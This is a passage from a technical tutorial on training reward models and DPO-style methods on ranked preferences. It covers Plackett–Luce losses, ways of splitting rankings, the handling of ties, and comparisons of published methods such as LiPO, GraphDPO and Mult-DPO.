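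When shuffled pairs cause overfitting, training accuracy rises far above accuracy on held-out prompts. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with each other about 73% of the time. At that rate, if labelers judge independently and are interchangeable, no model can predict a single labeler's new choices more than about 84% of the time. To reach 95% training accuracy on such data, a model would have to rely largely on memorized labels.

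Grouped training allows a more direct check. If each prompt appears in only one batch and training lasts one epoch, the accuracy on a batch just before its update measures performance on unseen prompts, so it should stay close to the held-out accuracy. If it rises well above the held-out accuracy, some prompts or responses probably occur more than once in the training data.

Held-out loss can reveal the problem before accuracy does. Suppose labelers prefer A to B 84% of the time and an overconfident model gives A a probability of 99%. The model picks the right response, but its average loss on that pair is 0.745, which is worse than the 0.693 it would get by giving each response a probability of 50%.

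Sharing prompts between the training and test sets hides overfitting, because a model can use memorised training pairs to answer test pairs. If 90% of the pairs are randomly assigned to training and the rest to testing, then with nine responses per prompt, about 74% of the test pairs follow logically from training pairs. A model that memorised the training pairs and guessed the rest would be right about 87% of the time. With four responses per prompt, it would be right about 72% of the time, which is similar to the accuracy of a sound reward model, and the difference between the two would show only on new prompts.

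The solution is to assign whole prompts to one set or the other. Ouyang and colleagues went further by dividing their data by the user who submitted the prompt, since one user's prompts may resemble each other. They also removed prompts that began with the same long stretch of text.

When variance is understated, results fail to repeat. Two models trained on different halves of the prompts differ by more than their error bars can account for, or an improvement that seemed significant disappears on a new test set. A weighting problem can be detected by measuring held-out accuracy separately for each value of K, the number of responses per prompt. If the model does well on prompts with nine responses and poorly on prompts with four, and changing the weights narrows the gap, the longer rankings were dominating the loss.

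## Training the language model directly on the parts of a ranking

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model itself on preferences, using implicit rewards as the scores. Developers still use it. *LLM-jp-4* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026), for example, describes two models whose final training combines supervised fine-tuning with DPO. Developers can split a ranking in the same ways as for a reward model, but with DPO a distorted score changes the text the model writes.

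### The ranking form of DPO

In the older approach, the last step of training raises the language model's expected reward while keeping the model close to a fixed reference model, usually the same model before preference training. Write π(y | x) for the probability that a model gives response y to prompt x. The quantity to maximise is the expected reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the trained model from the reference, so a larger β keeps the two closer together. Rafailov and colleagues start from the known solution to this problem:

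$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. It is a sum over every possible response to the prompt, which is far too many to compute. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \hat r(x,y) + \beta \log Z(x), \qquad \hat r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_r(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

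The first term is the implicit reward. The second depends on the prompt but not on the response. At stage k of the Plackett–Luce model, where the judge picks y_k from the responses that remain, the probability becomes

$$\frac{e^{\hat r(x,y_k) + \beta \log Z(x)}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{\hat r(x,y_j) + \beta \log Z(x)}} = \frac{Z(x)^\beta\, e^{\hat r(x,y_k)}}{Z(x)^\beta \sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{\hat r(x,y_j)}} = \frac{e^{\hat r(x,y_k)}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{\hat r(x,y_j)}}$$

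All the options at a stage answer the same prompt, so the factor Z(x)^β cancels at every stage. Writing π_θ for the model in training, the loss for one ranking is

$$L = -\sum_{k=1}^{K-1} \log \frac{\big(\pi_\theta(y_k \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_k \mid x)\big)^\beta}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} \big(\pi_\theta(y_j \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_j \mid x)\big)^\beta}$$

With two responses, this is the ordinary DPO loss. The constant also cancels in every pairwise split, because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt.

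Using implicit rewards doesn't restrict which preferences the model can represent. Rafailov and colleagues prove that if the reference model gives every response a nonzero probability, each reward function corresponds to exactly one language model. Two reward functions correspond to the same model only if they differ by an amount that depends on the prompt alone.

The smaller β is, the more a given gap between scores changes the model's behaviour. In the running example, A has a worth of 4 and C a worth of 1. At the optimum, with β = 1, training multiplies the odds of writing A instead of C by 4. With β = 0.5, which Rafailov and colleagues use for summarisation, it multiplies them by 4², or 16. With β = 0.1, their default, it multiplies them by 4¹⁰, or about a million.

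Computing the loss requires running both the model being trained and the reference model on each response and summing the log-probabilities of its tokens. As in reward-model training, each response needs only one pass through each model, however many pairs it appears in. Best versus worst uses only two of the K responses, so when K is above 4 it takes less than half the training computation of the stagewise and all-pairs splits, which use all K.

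### Three early methods

RRHF and Preference Ranking Optimization appeared in 2023, and LiPO followed in 2024. The three methods differ in how they split the ranking and what they use as a score.

RRHF uses all pairs. Its score s is the average log-probability per piece of text, with no reference model, and its ranking loss is

$$\sum_{i<j} \max(0,\; s_j - s_i)$$

where y₁ is the best response. A pair adds to this loss only if the model scores the worse response higher. This kind of loss is called a hinge loss, and here it has no margin, so the loss for a pair reaches zero as soon as the two scores are equal.

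Without a margin, conflicting rankings cause a problem. Suppose that judges put A above B in two thirds of rankings. If A's score exceeds B's by d, the average loss over all rankings is d/3, which comes from the third that put B first. If B's score exceeds A's by d, the average loss is 2d/3. The loss is lowest at d = 0, so the model doesn't learn that A is better, let alone by how much. RRHF also trains the model to reproduce the best response, which helps avoid this outcome.

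Preference Ranking Optimization uses the stagewise split. Like RRHF, it scores responses by their average log-probability and adds ordinary training on the best one. Its loss comes from the Plackett–Luce formula, so conflicting rankings can determine how far apart two responses' scores are.

LiPO's best-known version returns to all pairs and uses DPO's implicit rewards. It multiplies the logistic loss for each pair by the change in a ranking metric, discounted cumulative gain, that would follow from swapping the two responses. The weight is

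$$|G_i - G_j| \times \left| \frac{1}{\log_2(1+p_i)} - \frac{1}{\log_2(1+p_j)} \right|$$

Here G is a response's gain, which comes from its quality label, and p is its position in the current model's ranking. For the same difference in gain, the weight is proportional to 0.37 for a pair in positions 1 and 2 and to 0.07 for a pair in positions 3 and 4, so misordering the first pair counts about five times as much.

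These weights suit tasks where only the best few responses matter, but they can distort the scores. If the gains depend on where the judge placed each response, A's win over B gets a different weight when they rank first and second than when they rank first and third. Zhao and Xia's condition for a consistent split requires those two weights to be equal.

### The first training step with four responses

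Preference training usually starts with the trained model as an exact copy of the reference. The ratio of their probabilities is then 1 for every response, and every implicit reward is zero. Suppose that the judge ranks four responses A, B, C, D, from best to worst. At each stage of the stagewise split, the winner's score rises by 1 minus its current share of the worths, and each other option's score falls by its own share. In units of the step size, the pushes are:

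| Stage | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is the best of four | +3/4 | −1/4 | −1/4 | −1/4 |
| B is the best of three | | +2/3 | −1/3 | −1/3 |
| C is the better of two | | | +1/2 | −1/2 |
| Total | +0.75 | +0.42 | −0.08 | −1.08 |

The step pushes hardest on the worst response, which loses at every stage. It separates C from D by 1, B from C by 1/2, and A from B by only 1/3. With nine responses, it would separate the top two by 1/8 and the bottom two by 1.

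This pattern follows from the noise in the Plackett–Luce model. Gumbel noise has a long right tail, so an ordinary response sometimes gets a very high utility by chance. Very low utilities are rarer, so last place is stronger evidence of a low score than first place is of a high one. If the judge eliminates the worst response first, the pattern should reverse, with pushes of 1.08, 0.08, −0.42 and −0.75.

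The next table compares the splits over two steps. It uses a step size of 1 and gives each response its own adjustable score so that the changes are easy to see.

| Split | First push on A, B, C, D | Second push on A, B, C, D |
|---|---|---|
| Stagewise | 0.75, 0.42, −0.08, −1.08 | 0.57, 0.14, −0.25, −0.46 |
| All pairs, summed | 1.5, 0.5, −0.5, −1.5 | 0.44, 0.12, −0.12, −0.44 |
| Adjacent | 0.5, 0, 0, −0.5 | 0.38, 0.12, −0.12, −0.38 |
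| Best versus worst | 0.5, 0, 0, −0.5 | 0.27, 0, 0, −0.27 |

The stagewise split initially raises B's score by more than half as much as A's and leaves C's almost unchanged. The all-pairs split raises B's score and lowers C's by equal amounts, while the adjacent and best-versus-worst splits change neither score.

At the second step, the stagewise split pushes A up more than it pushes D down, because D already has a low score and thus a small share of the worths, so its further losses are expected. The adjacent split starts to separate B from C, while the best-versus-worst split still doesn't push either of them.

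These figures also affect the choice of learning rate. Averaging the all-pairs loss over its six pairs, instead of summing it, divides its first push by six, to 0.25, 0.08, −0.08 and −0.25. Comparing summed and averaged losses at the same learning rate therefore partly tests the effect of step size.

### From scores to probabilities

A language model has no separate adjustable score for each response. If c_i is the push on response i, the gradient step moves the model's parameters in the direction

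$$\beta \sum_{i=1}^{K} c_i\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

Because all the responses share these parameters, a response with no push can still become more or less likely, depending on how much it resembles the responses that the step raises or lowers. Under best versus worst, B and C change relative to each other only in this way.

The pushes add up to zero in every split, because each loss depends only on differences between scores. This leaves the overall level of the probabilities undetermined. Asadi, Han and colleagues (2025), in *C-3DPO*, show the consequence for a single pair. Suppose that β is 1, the reference model gives the winner a probability of 0.02 and the loser 0.01, and the training target is that the winner should be preferred ten times out of eleven. The target requires only that the winner become 20 times as likely as the loser. Probabilities of 0.4 and 0.02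 satisfy it, but so do 0.001 and 0.00005, with which the model has become less likely to write either response. (The paper prints 0.0002 for the last figure, which would give a ratio of 5.)

Using a whole ranking still leaves this freedom, because the ranking provides only K−1 ratios for K probabilities. All K can fall together while other text becomes more likely. Asadi and colleagues add a penalty that discourages the winner's and loser's probabilities from moving in the same direction. *Learning to Rank Caption Chains for Video-Text Alignment* adds ordinary training on text, with a weight of 0.1, after finding that models trained on rankings without it lost the ability to generate properly.

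The size of each update also matters. DPO makes smaller updates when the model already prefers the winner. Rafailov and colleagues also tried a simpler method that raises the winner's log-probability and lowers the loser's without this adjustment. On a summarisation task, the resulting model repeated words such as "when" over and over.

### Which pair to train on

Developers often sample several responses to each prompt, score them with a reward model rather than human judges, and run DPO on the highest- and lowest-scoring responses. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested whether this is the right pair to train on when many samples are available.

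Xiao and colleagues used four starting models, based on Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, and drew prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset. For their main experiment, they sampled 200 responses per prompt and calculated the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each prompt's rewards. They then picked seven responses per prompt: those with the lowest and highest rewards, and those with rewards closest to μ−2σ, μ−σ, μ, μ+σ and μ+2σ. They built a separate dataset from each of the 21 possible pairs and trained each of the four models on each dataset, producing 84 trained models.

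The 84 trained models were evaluated on AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 instructions for which an AI judge compares a model's answers with those of a fixed competitor. The main measure is a win rate corrected for answer length. In most cases, the best results came from pairing the response at μ+2σ with the one at μ−2σ. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this gave a win rate of 48.18%, about 3 percentage points higher than pairing the highest-ranked response with the lowest. Pairing μ+2σ with μ+σ gave only 34.63%. None of the trained models did worse than its starting model.

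Results for the highest-versus-lowest pair also did not improve with more samples. As the number per prompt rose from 5 to 200, results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct declined, and those for the other models fluctuated or eventually fell. Of the six pairs that Xiao and colleagues tracked, this one had the lowest training loss, which they read as a possible sign of overfitting. A related explanation, based on the DPO gradient, may be that when the lowest of 200 responses is obviously bad, the model soon learns to tell it from the best one, and the pair then contributes almost nothing to training.

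These results are weaker evidence about pairing the best response with the worst in short rankings. If rewards follow a normal distribution, the highest and lowest of 200 samples lie on average about 2.7 standard deviations from the mean, compared with about 1.2 for the highest and lowest of five. The best and worst of five samples are therefore closer together than the pair that worked best in the experiment.

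Xiao and colleagues' final recipe takes the highest-ranked of all n responses as the winner and the lowest-ranked of five random ones as the loser. Results improved as n grew, up to a point. They describe the lowest of five as a stand-in for μ−2σ, but under a normal distribution it averages about μ−1.2σ. The recipe's success suggests that the loser's exact position matters less than avoiding the most extreme responses.

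All 21 datasets contain one pair per prompt, so the experiment shows which single pair to keep, but not whether adding the middle responses would help.

### Why best versus worst can work despite distorting the scores

Under Plackett–Luce, comparing only the best and worst responses exaggerates the gaps between scores because it selects pairs by the outcome of the ranking. This selection also makes the comparisons more reliable. Across the 105 rankings in the running example, the best-versus-worst comparison agrees with the true scores 80% of the time, compared with 71% for all pairs and 67% for adjacent pairs. When a model needs to learn only the direction of improvement, a few reliable comparisons may help more than many less reliable ones.

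The exaggeration can also resemble a change in β. Suppose that a split multiplies every score gap by c. The trained model then satisfies

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{c\, r(x,y)/\beta}$$

which is the optimum for the true rewards with β/c in place of β. For five responses of nearly equal worth, best versus worst multiplies the gaps by about 2.08. Training with β = 0.1 therefore has the same optimum as training on a consistent split with β = 0.048. A developer who tries several values of β and keeps the best has already compensated for most of the distortion.

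This compensation works less well if K varies, because the factor grows with K. The compensation is also only approximate when the worths are far apart.

The distortion has no clear meaning in Xiao and colleagues' experiment, because a fixed reward model's preferences contain no true odds for a split to change. Win rates depend only on whether the model writes better answers, so they don't measure score gaps.

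### Whole rankings compared with pairs

Haldar, Xing and Song (2026), in *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*, compare DPO on pairs with DPO on complete rankings. For each UltraFeedback prompt, they collected responses from five models of varying ability and ranked the five responses by a reward model's scores. They kept only rankings in which neighbouring scores were well separated. They then ranked held-out responses by the trained model's average log-probability and measured the Spearman correlation with the reward model's order, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

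For Qwen2.5-0.5B, the correlation was 0.031 before training, 0.100 after pairwise DPO and 0.113 after ranking DPO. Each result is an average over five training runs, and the difference between the two methods is about six times its standard error. In two other models, the correlation was about 0.005 higher after ranking DPO than after pairwise DPO.

Both methods ran for the same number of steps, which may favour the complete rankings. If each step used the same number of training examples, the ranking method processed five responses for every two that the pairwise method processed. Complete rankings should have a small advantage even without this difference, because using all pairs is 92% as efficient as using the stagewise likelihood for five equally good responses.

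A better correlation also doesn't guarantee better writing. Haldar and colleagues had an AI judge compare each model's answers before and after training with ranking DPO. The trained version won between 49% and 69% of the time, depending on the model. The paper's main test of writing quality doesn't include pairwise DPO, so it can't show whether using the complete ranking helped.

The paper's own method, f-RPO, did better on both measures. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, its two main versions reached correlations of 0.149 and 0.165. It replaces the Plackett–Luce probabilities with terms that reward a response each time it appears as a winner and penalise it each time it appears as a loser. For a ranking of four, the paper's weights give a first push proportional to 0.5, 0.25, −0.11 and −0.64, which is close to the stagewise pattern. The improvement therefore probably comes from later steps, when f-RPO's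 push on a response depends on that response's score and not on the other responses' scores.

*Learning to Rank Caption Chains for Video-Text Alignment* tests rankings whose order is known by construction. An AI model starts with an accurate description of a video and adds one error at a time, keeping the earlier errors, so each caption is worse than the one before. The experiment trains two models that take video as input, PerceptionLM-1B and Qwen2.5-VL-3B, for 1,000 steps with each of several losses. An AI judge then rates the trained models' captions on a scale of 1 to 10.

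| Training on PE-Video captions | Relevance, PerceptionLM | Relevance, Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on the top two captions | 7.57 | 7.33 |
| Top caption against the rest as a group | 7.57 | 7.35 |
| All pairs, hinge loss | 7.58 | 7.34 |
| Stagewise ranking | 7.67 | 7.46 |

The stagewise loss does better for both models, but only by about a tenth of a point. In a separate test on 100 videos, human judges preferred the stagewise model's captions to the DPO model's 56% of the time. If each video was judged once, the standard error is 5 percentage points, so the result is compatible with no difference.

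The DPO baseline in this experiment is also weak because it trains on only the top two captions, which differ by one error, while the stagewise loss uses the whole chain. The comparison shows some benefit from using more captions, but it doesn't test DPO on all pairs or on the best and worst captions. The hinge loss uses all pairs, and its descriptiveness scores were almost the same as those of the stagewise loss, with 7.72 for both on PerceptionLM and 7.36 against 7.40 on Qwen.

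The benefit also depended on which parts of the model the researchers trained. When they froze Qwen's image-processing part, the stagewise loss scored 7.34 for relevance and DPO scored 7.33. When they trained the whole model, the scores were 7.46 and 7.35. A fine-grained ranking can help only if the model can detect the differences that determine the order.

A developer who has numerical ratings can use their sizes as well as their order. *Listwise Direct Preference Optimization with Multi-Dimensional Preference Mixing* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) turns the ratings into a target share for each response and trains the model's shares to match. The push on a response is its target share minus its current share. If four responses start with equal scores, each has a share of 0.25, so targets of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05 give first pushes of 0.25, 0.05, −0.10 and −0.20. If the best response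 has a target of 1, the method is the same as the first stage of the stagewise split.

Sun and colleagues report higher average accuracy than DPO on six benchmarks for all four models they tested, with gains of about 1 to 5 percentage points. However, their method also mixes ratings for different qualities, such as helpfulness and honesty, so training on the full list may not account for all of the gains.

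### Groups sampled during reinforcement learning

The methods above usually take their ranked responses from a fixed dataset, whereas reinforcement learning samples new ones as the model changes. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method, samples several responses to a prompt and scores each one. It subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training raises or lowers the probability of the corresponding response.

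One can replace these advantages with comparisons. For each response, count +1 for every response in the group that it beats and −1 for every response that beats it, then divide by the number of comparisons. If a response beats ρ of the other K−1 responses, its advantage is

$$\frac{\rho - (K - 1 - \rho)}{K-1} = \frac{2\rho - (K-1)}{K-1}$$

*Ordinal Credit Assignment* (Yu, 2026) proves that this average is the response's centred rank, which is its rank rescaled to run from −1 to 1 with an average of zero. Four responses get advantages of 1, 1/3, −1/3 and −1, whatever their scores are. These are two thirds the size of the first pushes from the all-pairs split. The all-pairs pushes then shrink as the model learns the order, while the centred ranks stay the same size.

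Replacing rewards with ranks can also change whether training raises or lowers a response's probability. Suppose four responses have rewards of 10, 1, 0.9 and 0.8. The group's average is 3.2, so GRPO gives the second response an advantage of −0.55 and lowers its probability. The same response has a centred rank of +1/3, so training on ranks raises its probability. Ranks limit the effect of a single extreme score, but they also treat the gap of 9 at the top as equal to the gap of 0.1 at the bottom.

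Yu tested such updates on small networks that control simulated machines, not on language models. For each update, Yu sampled groups of eight attempts from the same starting state and compared the attempts still running at each moment. On four tasks, the results didn't differ significantly from those of GRPO with numerical rewards, but they varied so much between runs that Yu could establish equivalence on only one task, LunarLander. Yu lists GOPO and Pref-GRPO among earlier methods that apply ranks or win rates to groups of responses or images.

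In the same experiments, Yu also tried matching the attempts at random into disjoint pairs at every time step, which used about 15% as many comparisons as comparing all pairs. This kept 98% of the full performance on LunarLander, but only 81% on HalfCheetah, which simulates a running animal. Comparing all pairs at every tenth step used about 10% of the comparisons and kept 99% of the performance on HalfCheetah.

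Training on random pairs gives the same expected advantage as training on all pairs, but each estimate is much noisier. With four responses, the second-best one wins two of its three possible comparisons. If training uses all pairs, its advantage is always 1/3. If training uses one random pair for that response, its advantage is 1 two thirds of the time and −1 one third of the time, so training sometimes lowers the probability of a good response. When the full ranking of the sampled responses is already available, there is no reason to accept this noise, because calculating centred ranks takes almost no compute.

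A ranking can also be used to choose which samples to train on. *Follow the Winners* (de Vries, Lawrence and Dai, 2026) stores past attempts, repeatedly draws a small random batch from them, and trains the model to reproduce the best few in each batch. If each batch contains two attempts and the method keeps the better one, an attempt's chance of selection is proportional to the number of stored attempts it beats. With four stored attempts, the chances from best to worst are 1/2, 1/3, 1/6 and 0, the same as their shares of the wins in the all-pairs split.

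This method doesn't need several attempts at the same prompt, which helps when an agent can't return to its starting point. De Vries and colleagues report that it matched GRPO on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, and matched published results on Search-R1, a set of search tasks. But if the stored attempts come from different tasks, a mediocre attempt at an easy task can rank above a good attempt at a hard one.

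Another problem with updates based only on order is that they can favour an action with a lower average reward when outcomes are random. In Yu's example, one action always earns 0, while another earns 1 nine times out of ten and loses 20 otherwise. The second action wins 90% of comparisons, so training on comparisons favours it, although it loses 1.1 on average. GRPO also favoured the worse action in all 20 of Yu's test runs, because dividing by the group's standard deviation shrinks rare large losses. The problem can arise for an agent whose actions have unpredictable results, but not when a fixed reward model scores a finished response, since the same response always gets the same score.

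## Ties, incomparable responses and unreliable positions

Judges don't always rank every response. Suppose a checking program marks eight answers to a maths problem and finds four right and four wrong. To produce a ranking, a training script sorts the answers by mark and puts the four right answers in some order, perhaps the order in which the model wrote them. In the resulting ranking of eight, the checker determined only which answers fill the top four places.

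Splitting this ranking turns the invented order among answers with the same mark into training data. The all-pairs split gives 28 comparisons, of which 16 set a right answer against a wrong one and 12 compare answers with the same mark. The adjacent split does worse, since only one of its seven comparisons, fourth place over fifth, sets a right answer against a wrong one. The best-versus-worst split compares a right answer with a wrong one here, but if all eight answers are right, the order in its only comparison is invented too.

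The damage depends on how the script orders the tied answers. A random order favours none of them on average, but it pulls their scores together, because equal scores best predict a random order. A fixed rule teaches the model to prefer whatever the rule puts first, such as longer answers. The stagewise loss initially separates the bottom of a list most strongly, so an invented order among the wrong answers changes the scores more than one among the right answers.

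A tie also differs from an incomparable pair. A judge who calls two responses equally good is saying that their scores should be equal. If the judge instead finds one more accurate and the other clearer, and won't choose between them, we don't learn which score should be higher. Most of the methods below treat both cases as if the judge had given no information.

### Adding up the compatible rankings

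Suppose a judge puts A and B above C without ordering A and B. Two full rankings are compatible with this, ABC and BAC. Only one of them can occur at a time, so their probabilities add up. With worths of 4, 2 and 1,

$$P(A \text{ and } B \text{ over } C) = \frac{40}{105} + \frac{24}{105} = \frac{64}{105} \approx 0.61$$

Multiplying the probability that A ranks above C by the probability that B ranks above C gives 4/5 × 2/3 = 8/15, or about 0.53. This is too low because both comparisons involve C, so they aren't independent.

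The sum is the exact likelihood of what the judge reported. Maximising it recovers the right scores if the judge follows Plackett–Luce and the sizes of the groups don't depend on the responses. If judges declare a tie whenever two responses seem close, the sum leaves out the information in the tie itself.

The general formula treats the two groups differently. Let T be a top group of k responses and W_L the total worth of the responses below it. Then

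$$P(T \text{ over the rest}) = \sum_{\rho} \prod_{t=1}^{k} \frac{w_{\rho(t)}}{W_L + \sum_{j=t}^{k} w_{\rho(j)}}$$

where the sum runs over every order ρ of the top group. The lower group enters only through its total worth, because the probabilities of all its possible orders sum to 1. A single winner over any number of unordered losers therefore needs no summation, and "A over B and C" has probability 4/7. A top group of four needs 24 terms, and one of eight needs 40,320.

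In *Mult-DPO*, Zhu, Steck and colleagues (2026) give an equivalent formula with 2^k terms instead of k!. It starts from 1, subtracts the probability that the lower group beats each top response, and corrects for double counting. For A and B over C, this gives 1 − 1/5 − 1/3 + 1/7, which is again 64/105. Zhu and colleagues call direct training on the exact sum infeasible even for a moderate k, but eight top responses need only 256 terms, which take almost no time to compute compared with running a language model on eight responses.

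Very large groups have a cheaper exact form too. In the race picture of Plackett–Luce, every top response must finish before the first of the lower ones. Averaging over that finishing time gives

$$P(T \text{ over the rest}) = \int_0^1 \prod_{i \in T} \left(1 - u^{\,w_i/W_L}\right) du$$

For A and B over C, the integrand is (1 − u⁴)(1 − u²), and the integral is 64/105. A computer can approximate the integral by evaluating the integrand at a fixed set of points, and the work at each point grows in proportion to k. The exponential growth in computation is therefore an obstacle mainly for partial orders that don't fall into layers.

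### Breaking a partial order into sets

*Computational and Statistical Tradeoffs in Learning to Rank* (Khetan and Oh, 2016) reduces computation by limiting the size of the groups. Its method first divides the items into as many layers as possible without adding comparisons that aren't in the data, so that every item in a layer beats every item in the layers below. Each layer except the last then becomes one sub-preference, which ranks the set of items in that layer above all the items below it.

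One of their examples has six items. The user prefers items 1 and 2 to items 3 and 4, item 3 to item 5, and items 4 and 5 to item 6. Together with the comparisons they imply, these make 12 pairwise preferences. Only the last item has a known order against all the others, so pairwise breaking has no comparison it can safely use. The layers are {1, 2}, {3, 4, 5} and {6}. They keep 11 of the 12 preferences and lose only item 3 over item 5, which share a layer because item 4 is not comparable with either of them.

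The analyst chooses a limit M and fits the scores by maximising

$$\sum_{j} \; \sum_{T \in \mathcal{T}_j,\; |T| \le M} \log P(T \text{ over everything below it})$$

where 𝒯_j is the collection of layers above the lowest one in user j's partial order. In the example, M = 1 keeps nothing, M = 2 keeps "items 1 and 2 over the rest", and M = 3 keeps both sub-preferences. Khetan and Oh prove that the objective has no false peaks, because it is concave in the scores. They also prove that the estimate is consistent when the layer sizes are fixed in advance and M is large enough to keep at least one layer.

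A higher M uses more of the information in each user's ranking but takes about M! operations per layer. In the standard case, with layers of one item, two items, three items and so on, the typical error is proportional to 1/(M√n) for n users. Doubling M therefore reduces the error as much as collecting four times as many partial rankings.

They tested this on 256 simulated items. Each user saw 32 of them and returned layers of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 items, ranked above the rest, which were left unordered. The error fell as the number of users grew and was smaller for larger M. A method that used every implied pair stopped improving, as it had in their simulations of pairwise breaking.

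In another simulation, with 512 items and 100,000 users, the method did about as well as one that also knew the order within each top set, as long as the set was a small part of a list of 32. This is because the order then adds little information. If all items are equally good and a user names the best three of 32, learning their order adds less than 0.1% to the Fisher information. The user makes all three choices from nearly the same set of competitors, so the first and third choices are almost equally strong evidence.

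By the same calculation for four responses under Plackett–Luce, naming the best two without ordering them gives as much information as 2.72 independent comparisons. Ordering those two adds the equivalent of 0.11 comparisons, while ordering the bottom two adds 1. If the model is right, a labeler who has named the best two and has time for only one more judgment should order the two worst.

Tests on real preferences gave similar results. Khetan and Oh took 5,000 people's rankings of 10 kinds of sushi, removed the order within the top m and within the rest, and compared the fitted scores with those from the full dataset. For m up to 6, their method matched one that used the order of the top m. They also turned 24,983 people's ratings of jokes into layers of two to five jokes. Their method again came close to the method with more ordering information, and it did better than pairwise breaking.

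Sets work poorly when one response is incomparable with several others. If A beats C but the judge can't compare B with either, the responses can't be divided into layers, and set-wise breaking loses even the preference for A over C.

### GraphDPO and its layers

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pairs*, apply a similar idea to direct training. Their method, GraphDPO, draws an arrow from each response to every response it beats. Each response that beats something then contributes one loss term, the loss for choosing it from a set made up of itself and the responses it beats. With s for the implicit reward,

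$$\ell_i = -s_i + \log\Big(e^{s_i} + \sum_{j:\, i \succ j} e^{s_j}\Big)$$

and the loss for a prompt is the average of these terms. Tied responses have no arrow between them, so neither appears in the other's term, and a prompt on which all responses tie adds no loss. For a strict ranking, the terms are those of the stagewise split. When the responses fall into layers, running totals make the arithmetic proportional to K.

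GraphDPO handles overlap among the losers exactly, but not overlap among the winners. For "A over B and C", its single term gives the correct probability, 4/7. For "A and B over C", it has one term for A against C and another for B against C, and their probabilities multiply to 8/15, as if the two pairs were independent. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the loss is in general a surrogate for Plackett–Luce, and they don't claim that it recovers the right scores.

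They trained 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models on eight sampled responses per prompt. GSM8K contains school maths problems, MATH-500 harder ones, and APPS programming tasks.

| Method | GSM8K | MATH-500 | APPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, best versus worst | 87.05% | 82.70% | 68.35% |
| Stagewise, with ties put in an order | 88.82% | 82.30% | 68.84% |
| GraphDPO | 92.42% | 87.40% | 72.93% |

The second and third rows come closest to directly testing the effect of invented orders, because the stagewise baseline is GraphDPO without its treatment of ties. They differ by 3.6 to 5.1 percentage points, several times the variation between training runs. Answers on the two maths tasks are either right or wrong, so a strict ranking of eight consists mostly of invented comparisons between two right answers or two wrong ones, which leaves a lot of damage for the treatment of ties to prevent.

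When a verified solution is available, GraphDPO can add it as an extra response ranked above the wrong ones. With two samples per prompt, this raised accuracy on GSM8K from 88.78% to 91.81%. With eight, accuracy rose only from 92.42% to 92.75%, because a group that large usually contains a correct answer already.

These experiments provide much less evidence about rankings with many layers. On APPS, the layers come from the fraction of tests a program passes, and the untrained model's samples formed three or more layers on only 17.8% of prompts. Accuracy rose by 16.8 points over the untrained model on prompts with two layers and by 36.2 points on those with four or more, but prompts whose samples vary that much may be easier to improve on with any loss.

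Ranking by the fraction of tests passed also creates comparisons that the tests don't support. A program that passes three tests ranks above one that passes two different tests, even though each passes tests that the other fails. Liu and colleagues define their loss for partial orders without layers but didn't evaluate it on such orders.

Averaging the loss terms also changes how much each prompt counts. If one answer in eight is right, the first step raises its score by 7/8 of the step size under both GraphDPO and the exact sum. If seven are right, the first step lowers the wrong answer's score by 1.72 times the step size under the exact sum, but only 0.5 times under GraphDPO. GraphDPO therefore gives relatively more weight to hard prompts, where few answers are right. This may help training, but it is unrelated to ties.

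### Mult-DPO and its bound

Recommender systems often know that a user liked several items and ignored others, with no order inside either group. For such data, Zhu and colleagues replace the exact sum with the probability of an easier event. Put the responses in an urn in proportion to their worths and draw k times, returning the ball after each draw. The surrogate is the probability that each of the k liked items comes up exactly once:

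$$P_{\text{mult}} = k! \prod_{i \in T} \frac{w_i}{W}$$

where W is the total worth of all the items. In Plackett–Luce, the judge removes each winner, so later winners face less competition. Here every winner faces the full set, which makes the surrogate probability too low. For A and B over C it is 2 × 4/7 × 2/7 = 16/49, or 0.33, compared with the exact 0.61.

Because the surrogate is never above the exact probability, its loss is never below the exact loss, and pushing it down puts a ceiling on the loss that matters. Zhu and colleagues prove that the difference between the two losses is at most

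$$(k-1) \log\left(1 + \frac{W_T}{W_L}\right)$$

where W_T is the total worth of the liked items and W_L that of the others. In the example, the limit is log 7, or 1.95, and the actual difference is 0.62. With a single liked item, the two losses are equal. The bound is tighter when the other items have high scores, so they suggest choosing negatives that the model finds tempting. Successful training works against this, since it raises W_T relative to W_L.

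The surrogate also favors equal shares among the liked items, a preference the user never expressed. Its push on a liked item is 1 − k·w_i/W, which turns negative once the item's share, w_i/W, exceeds 1/k. When the current worths are 4, 2 and 1 and the judge puts A and B over C, the pushes on A, B and C are −0.14, +0.43 and −0.29, whereas the exact sum gives +0.13, +0.30 and −0.43. Mult-DPO lowers A's score even though A is a winner, because drawing each winner once is most likely when they have equal shares.

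This affects the scores it learns. If judges reported only which response came last in each of the running example's 105 rankings, they would report C 64 times, B 30 times and A 11 times.

| Loss | Fitted worths of A, B, C |
|---|---|
| Exact sum | 4, 2, 1 |
| GraphDPO, or separate pairs | 5.82, 2.13, 1 |
| Mult-DPO | 2.29, 1.83, 1 |

GraphDPO exaggerates the gaps and Mult-DPO shrinks them, though both keep the order.

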